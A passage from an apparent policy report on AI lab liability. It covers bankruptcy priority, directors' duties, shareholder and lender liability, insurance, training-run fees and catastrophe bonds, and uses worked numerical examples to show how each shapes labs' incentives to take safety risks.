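| Stop | – | 60 | 0 |
| Run, paid for by a new shareholder | 21 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Run, paid for by a new senior lender | 20 | 41.5 | 14 |
| Run, senior lender, accident victims collect first | 20 | 35 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the bad outcome includes an accident and that the victims, with claims of at least 30, collect before anyone else. The new lender would then get nothing if the run failed, so it would need a promise of about 57 if the run succeeded. The new shareholder's figure stays at 21 because her shares were already worthless in the bad outcome.

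Putting victims first therefore restrains the lender but not the shareholder. This makes a large difference for very bad runs. With a safe senior loan, the old shareholders gain even from a run with a 5% chance of success, because the old creditors bear the cost of failure. With victims first, they gain only if the chance is above one in three, which is also the lowest chance a new shareholder would accept. The run in the example is just above that threshold, so it would still go ahead.

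If the old creditors had a veto, they would stop the run in every version, since they expect 60 if it stops and less if it goes ahead. The veto would also block some good runs. If the chance of success were 40%, a run paid for by a new shareholder would add 2 to the lab's total value, but the old creditors would expect only 58 and would refuse. The shareholder could still win them over by giving them part of her expected profit of 4, if there were few enough of them to bargain with.

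Loan contracts often restrict new senior debt for this reason. Compute suppliers seem to have no similar say over a lab's next training run, so changing their place in the order of payment would not let them stop it.

### When shareholders collect out of turn

Under strict priority, shareholders get nothing until the company has repaid its creditors in full, but American bankruptcies have often worked differently. A 1990 study by Eberhart and two colleagues found that the original shareholders of companies in bankruptcy kept an average of 7.6% of the company's value. *Absolute Priority Rule Violations and Risk Incentives for Financially Distressed Firms*, by Eberhart and Senbet (1993), opens with a 1990 Wall Street Journal article about why shares in the airline Pan Am traded at $2.50 when its senior debt was worth only 30 to 40 cents on the dollar. One possible explanation is that investors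 expected shareholders to get something even if creditors were not fully repaid.

Eberhart and Senbet argued that these departures from strict priority reduce the incentive to gamble when a company is in distress. In the example above, suppose shareholders could count on 10% of whatever the lab had left in a bankruptcy. They would get 6 if the lab stopped. If a new shareholder paid for the run, the shares would be worth about 23 on average, and she would need 20 of that to break even. That would leave the old shareholders about 3, so they would rather stop.

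This works less well against a senior lender. The run would then be worth about 16 to the old shareholders, still far more than the 6 they would get from stopping. They would choose to stop only if they kept at least roughly 35% of what was left in a bankruptcy, which is several times what shareholders typically got.

Bebchuk (2002), in *Ex Ante Costs of Violating Absolute Priority in Bankruptcy*, pointed out that the same departures make shareholders more willing to take risks beforehand. Suppose a healthy lab owes 100. A cautious plan would leave it worth 150, and a risky plan has an equal chance of leaving it worth 195 or 80. Under strict priority, shareholders expect 50 from the cautious plan and 47.5 from the risky one, so they prefer the cautious plan. If they could also keep 10% of the assets in a bankruptcy, the risky plan would be worth 51.5 to them. They would then choose it, even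 though it lowers the lab's average value from 150 to 137.5.

The two arguments are compatible. Letting shareholders keep some of their investment when a company fails gives them less to lose if the company is healthy and something to protect if it is already failing. Anthropic and OpenAI are far from bankruptcy, so Bebchuk's warning seems more relevant to them now. It would apply equally to a government rescue that left a failed lab's shareholders with part of their investment.

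### Where compute suppliers and victims would rank

A bankrupt lab could keep a compute contract if it made up the missed payments. If it abandoned the contract, American law would treat that as a breach just before the bankruptcy, so the supplier's claim for its losses would rank no higher than other unsecured debts. The lab would have to pay for any computing it used during the bankruptcy before it paid those unsecured debts.

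The supplier could usually claim only the loss that remained after it resold the capacity. If that loss was 40 and the lab could pay unsecured creditors 25 cents on the dollar, the supplier would recover 10. Landlords do worse, because the law caps their claims for future rent at roughly one to three years' worth. The cap could apply to the owner of a data centre if the contract counts as a lease of the building rather than a sale of computing services.

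People harmed by a lab's model would generally have unsecured claims too, so they and the suppliers would share what remained after the secured lenders had collected. If 100 remained, and suppliers claimed 300 and victims 100, everyone would get a quarter of their claim, so the victims would get 25. If victims ranked first, they would get the full 100 and the suppliers would get nothing.

A rule like that would give suppliers a reason to ask about safety before signing a contract. But they could protect themselves by demanding collateral or payment in advance, which would put them ahead of the victims again unless the law ranked victims above secured lenders as well. The rule would also come too late to affect the terms of contracts labs have already signed, some of which run into the 2040s.

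### Directors' duties to creditors

A court can change what a troubled company does without giving creditors a veto. In a 1991 case about the film studio MGM, Delaware judge William Allen said that directors of a company close to insolvency owe their duty to the whole enterprise and are not merely agents of its shareholders.

In a footnote, Allen gave the example of a company that owed its bondholders $12 million and whose only asset was a court judgment under appeal. The appeal had a 25% chance of bringing in $51 million and would otherwise bring in $4 million or nothing. Its average value was $15.55 million, so the company should accept an offer to settle for $17.5 million. But settling would leave shareholders with $5.5 million after the bondholders were paid, while the appeal was worth an average of $9.75 million to them, so directors who served only the shareholders would reject the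 offer.

Becker and Strömberg's *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (2012) used the ruling as a natural experiment. The ruling bound companies incorporated in Delaware, about 44% of the sample, but not those incorporated elsewhere. The paper compared the two groups over the three years before the ruling and the three years after.

Among the half of companies closest to default, the ruling seems to have reduced debt overhang. Capital spending at the Delaware companies rose by 0.48% of assets relative to the others, or about 7% of its average level. They also raised more money from shareholders, by 0.89% of assets a year, or about 15% of the average. The standard deviation of their returns on assets fell by 0.76 percentage points, roughly a ninth of its average, which fits with less risk-shifting.

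The evidence on risk is weaker. Becker and Strömberg tried four ways of identifying distressed companies, and the fall in volatility was statistically significant with only two of them. They could not explain why volatility rose at Delaware companies far from default, or observe which decisions had made the distressed companies less volatile.

Shareholders apparently did not see the ruling as a defeat. On the day the news broke, shares in Delaware companies gained 0.61% relative to other companies' shares, counting each company equally. Lenders can offer better terms when they worry less about a company gambling, and the share of new bonds with covenants fell by about 11 percentage points.

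Delaware's courts partly reversed the ruling in 2004 and 2007. Creditors can no longer bring direct claims against directors for breaching this duty, but directors still have a defence against shareholders who accuse them of being too cautious. LSTA, a trade association for the corporate loan market, reports critics' argument that the 2007 decision, *Gheewalla*, has helped borrowers act against their lenders, for example by moving collateral out of reach.

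The remaining defence would make it easier for directors of a nearly bankrupt lab to turn down a desperate training run, but it would not require them to. It also does not cover a rich lab whose next model might hurt people who have never lent it money.

### Should shareholders pay for the harm?

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed removing limited liability for harm to outsiders. If a company could not pay its victims in full, its shareholders would owe the shortfall in proportion to their shares. No shareholder would have to cover for another who couldn't pay, so investors could still buy shares without checking who owned the rest.

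In the earlier example of a lab without debt, making shareholders pay for the damage to outsiders would change their decision. The dangerous run would be worth 12.5 to them instead of 112.5, so they would choose caution, which is worth 90.

The main difficulty would be collecting the money from shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion did $10 trillion of damage, and victims took everything the company had. If shareholders owed the rest in proportion to their holdings, someone with $1,000 of shares would still owe about $6,700. Many shareholders could not pay, and others would live where an American court could not easily reach them. The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that such investors would buy the shares from everyone else, because the shares would be worth more to people who could avoid paying.

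That objection is weaker for a lab than for most companies, because some of a lab's largest shareholders are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are rich and easy to sue. But they would also have good reason to sell their shares once they became worried, leaving them with owners who had less to lose.

Parent companies provide some evidence, because a parent is its subsidiary's shareholder. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and before 1998 some courts made parents pay for insolvent subsidiaries they had been able to control. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting plant.

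*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where courts had already applied a narrow rule. It also compares plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection.

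Those plants polluted more because they took fewer precautions. Work on cleaner production methods fell by 15–17%, while output and employment did not detectably change. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter, and in plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

If AI companies responded in the same way, weaker liability would lead them to do less testing and monitoring, and their training runs might be no larger than before. Outsiders would find that hard to see. The study also suggests watching where a parent company puts its most dangerous work. SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta could each pay for a serious accident, but a thinly funded subsidiary could not, and the parent might not have to pay the rest.

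An effect of 5–9% is real but modest. Cleaning up one of these sites costs $43 million on average, which most large parent companies can pay, so changing who is liable might matter more where the possible damage is far larger. But polluters can't always pay the largest cleanup claims. The government sought $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell, which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction of it.

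### How lender liability can backfire

The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that making lenders pay for accidents can cause more accidents, even though it ought to give lenders a reason to refuse dangerous projects.

Suppose an owner borrows 40 for a project that produces 100 if nothing goes wrong. An accident would leave the project worth nothing and cause 80 of damage to outsiders. Careful testing would take time and effort that the owner values at 10, and would cut the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%. The lender can't see whether she does this testing.

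If the lender is not liable, it breaks even when a careful owner promises to repay about 44. The owner keeps the other 56 if all goes well. Testing makes that outcome 20 percentage points more likely, which is worth about 11 to her, so she tests.

If the lender must pay for the damage, it needs a repayment of about 53 even from a careful owner. That would leave her only 47, so testing would be worth about 9 to her, less than it costs, and she would stop. The lender expects this and demands 91, which still leaves her a small profit on average. The project goes ahead without testing, which makes an accident three times as likely.

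In this example, the owner would keep testing if the lender were liable for up to a little under 50 of the damage. Liability up to that amount would get victims some money without making accidents more likely. The economist Dieter Balkenborg showed in 2001 that the best level of liability also depends on the lender's bargaining power.

The problem arises because the lender can't see the testing. If it could, it would make testing a condition of the loan, and full liability would then encourage safety. Blackstone and the banks behind Anthropic's chips probably can't judge a lab's safety work well. Google could, because it has its own frontier lab, but Anthropic would have good reasons not to show its unreleased models to a rival.

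For everyday mistakes, it may not matter much whether the law makes the lab or the businesses using its models liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one AI developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of the chatbot's errors but will pay more for a safer model, so the developer has some reason to improve it. The developer may still invest too little, because it doesn't capture all of the benefit. Making the developer liable leads to similar results in Tsoy's analysis, presumably because the price of access adjusts.

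Tsoy's model covers small, frequent errors, not catastrophes. A patient whose hospital loses power because of a rogue AI has no contract with the lab, and so has no price to renegotiate.

### Could the leading labs pay?

Liability works best on companies that can afford to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups plausibly could not, and the answer for OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster.

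The figures behind that judgement date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion with about 8% of its cash, and OpenAI could probably afford it too. If an accident did $20 billion of damage and a court could establish who had caused it, the leading labs' shareholders would bear the loss themselves.

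Even before the labs became so rich, Trout concluded that a shortage of money to pay damages was not the industry's main problem. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout thought the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders mattered more, as did the fact that safety research helps rivals as well as the lab that pays for it.

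This argument is persuasive for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars. But the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover, and a disaster could cost far more. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion. A $10 trillion disaster would bankrupt any lab and its insurers.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts make labs pay extra, in punitive damages, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, because no lab could pay for the harm if the disaster actually happened.

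Suppose a careless lab has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, but could pay only $200 billion in damages. The unpaid $800 billion is an expected cost of $800 million that the lab doesn't bear. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 2% chance of causing a minor accident. If a court would add $40 billion to the damages for that accident, the lab's expected damages would rise by $800 million, and its owners would take the whole danger into account.

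The damages depend heavily on the court's estimate of the risk. If a jury thought the risk of disaster was 1%, the same calculation would give punitive damages of $400 billion, twice what the lab could pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that such estimates would vary widely from court to court and that the approach might violate constitutional limits on punishment. A lab might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than better safeguards. There may also be few minor accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger.

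Trout proposes instead that the government charge labs a fee for each large training run, in return for covering disasters that private insurers can't. For the hypothetical run near the start of the report, which had a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage, the fee would be $200 million. The shareholders' expected profit of $100 million would become an expected loss of $100 million, and they would not fund the run. The fee works in cases where ordinary liability fails, because the lab pays it before the run, while it still has money.

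Somebody would still have to estimate the 1%. At 0.1%, the fee would be $20 million and the run would go ahead. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the labs' own, and scoring their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The method pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, which rewards honesty if most of the others are honest too. A lab has a reason to understate its own danger, so the government could exclude a lab's answers when setting that lab's fee.

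A fee that doesn't vary with a developer's precautions would do much less. The American government once charged nuclear operators for similar cover according to each plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully once it was built. A charge based only on the computing used in a training run would have the same weakness, though it would make larger runs more expensive.

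### What insurers cover

Insurance for ordinary AI mistakes already exists, often because older policies don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from existing cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers have not priced that risk, and a growing number now exclude it. A few have begun to offer cover written specifically for AI.

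Insurance mostly doesn't cover AI catastrophes. According to Trout's 2025 article, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the main ways an AI accident could become a disaster. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. For the worst cases, they discuss a mutual insurer owned by the labs, catastrophe bonds and government backing, all of which are still proposals.

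Insurance might not make a rich lab more careful. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and $60 million of testing would halve that chance. The testing saves $100 million in expected damages, so an uninsured lab that could pay the $20 billion should do it. If the lab buys full insurance at a fixed premium, it loses that incentive. If the insurer can check the testing and cut the premium by $100 million, the lab has the same incentive as it did without insurance.

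Insurance is useful when the insurer judges the danger better than the lab's own executives do. That may be common in a young industry with optimistic founders, but insurers normally learn from past claims, which are a weaker guide when the models change every few months. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers rely more on tests of the current model, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a client's network.

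A legal requirement to carry insurance would be more powerful, because an insurer could stop a lab from operating by refusing cover. This would be the closest equivalent to the creditors' veto in the first example, except that the insurer would be worrying about harm to outsiders. Trout favours a requirement limited to catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. In a mutual, each lab would pay part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to object when one of them took a reckless risk. Trout would not let a lab meet the requirement with a "captive", an insurer that the lab itself owns, because the risk would stay inside the company.

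Trout works for an insurer that specialises in AI and would presumably benefit from such a law, although the company did not fund the article. The 2026 report also has several co-authors who work for insurers or insurance brokers. Their account of what existing policies cover is useful, but they may be too optimistic about how quickly the market could grow.

### Bonds that pay out after an accident

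Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The investors earn a high rate of interest on the money they put up, but lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that large AI incidents may lead to a similar market for AI. A bond with a simple trigger, such as the number of hours a service is down, pays out quickly, but the payout may not match what victims have lost.

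If a lab sponsored a $1 billion bond of this kind and then caused a disaster, investors would lose the money and the lab would use it to pay victims, so the bond could make the lab more careful only through the interest it charged. If investors thought a disaster had a 2% chance of happening each year, they would want at least $20 million a year in extra interest. After an alarming safety test, they might put the chance at 6% and want at least $60 million a year for the next bond. A frontier lab would hardly notice the added $40 million, but its board, shareholders and regulators would have a public estimate of how much more dangerous investors thought the lab had become.

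A security that diluted the owners after an accident would hurt them more directly. Banks already issue bonds that can turn into shares when the bank's capital falls too low, and some of these leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. A version for AI could convert after a serious incident, with an independent investigator deciding whether one had happened.

Suppose a lab is worth 1,000 and its next run would add 15 on average, after costs, but has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident. If the lab had to give 20% of its shares to a victims' fund after an incident, the owners would expect to lose about 20 that way, more than the 15 they would gain, so they would turn the run down. The lab would not need spare cash to pay, and the loss would fall on the founders and staff who decide whether to go ahead, as well as on outside investors.

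The shares should go to victims or some other public purpose, because ordinary bondholders who received them might profit from an accident. The lab would also have a strong reason to hide an incident or argue that it was not serious enough to count. And the threat of losing a 20% stake would not help deter a disaster that destroyed the company, because the stake would be worthless.

A lab could issue a security like this without a new law. Its founders would have to agree to it in advance, while they could still expect to keep all their shares.
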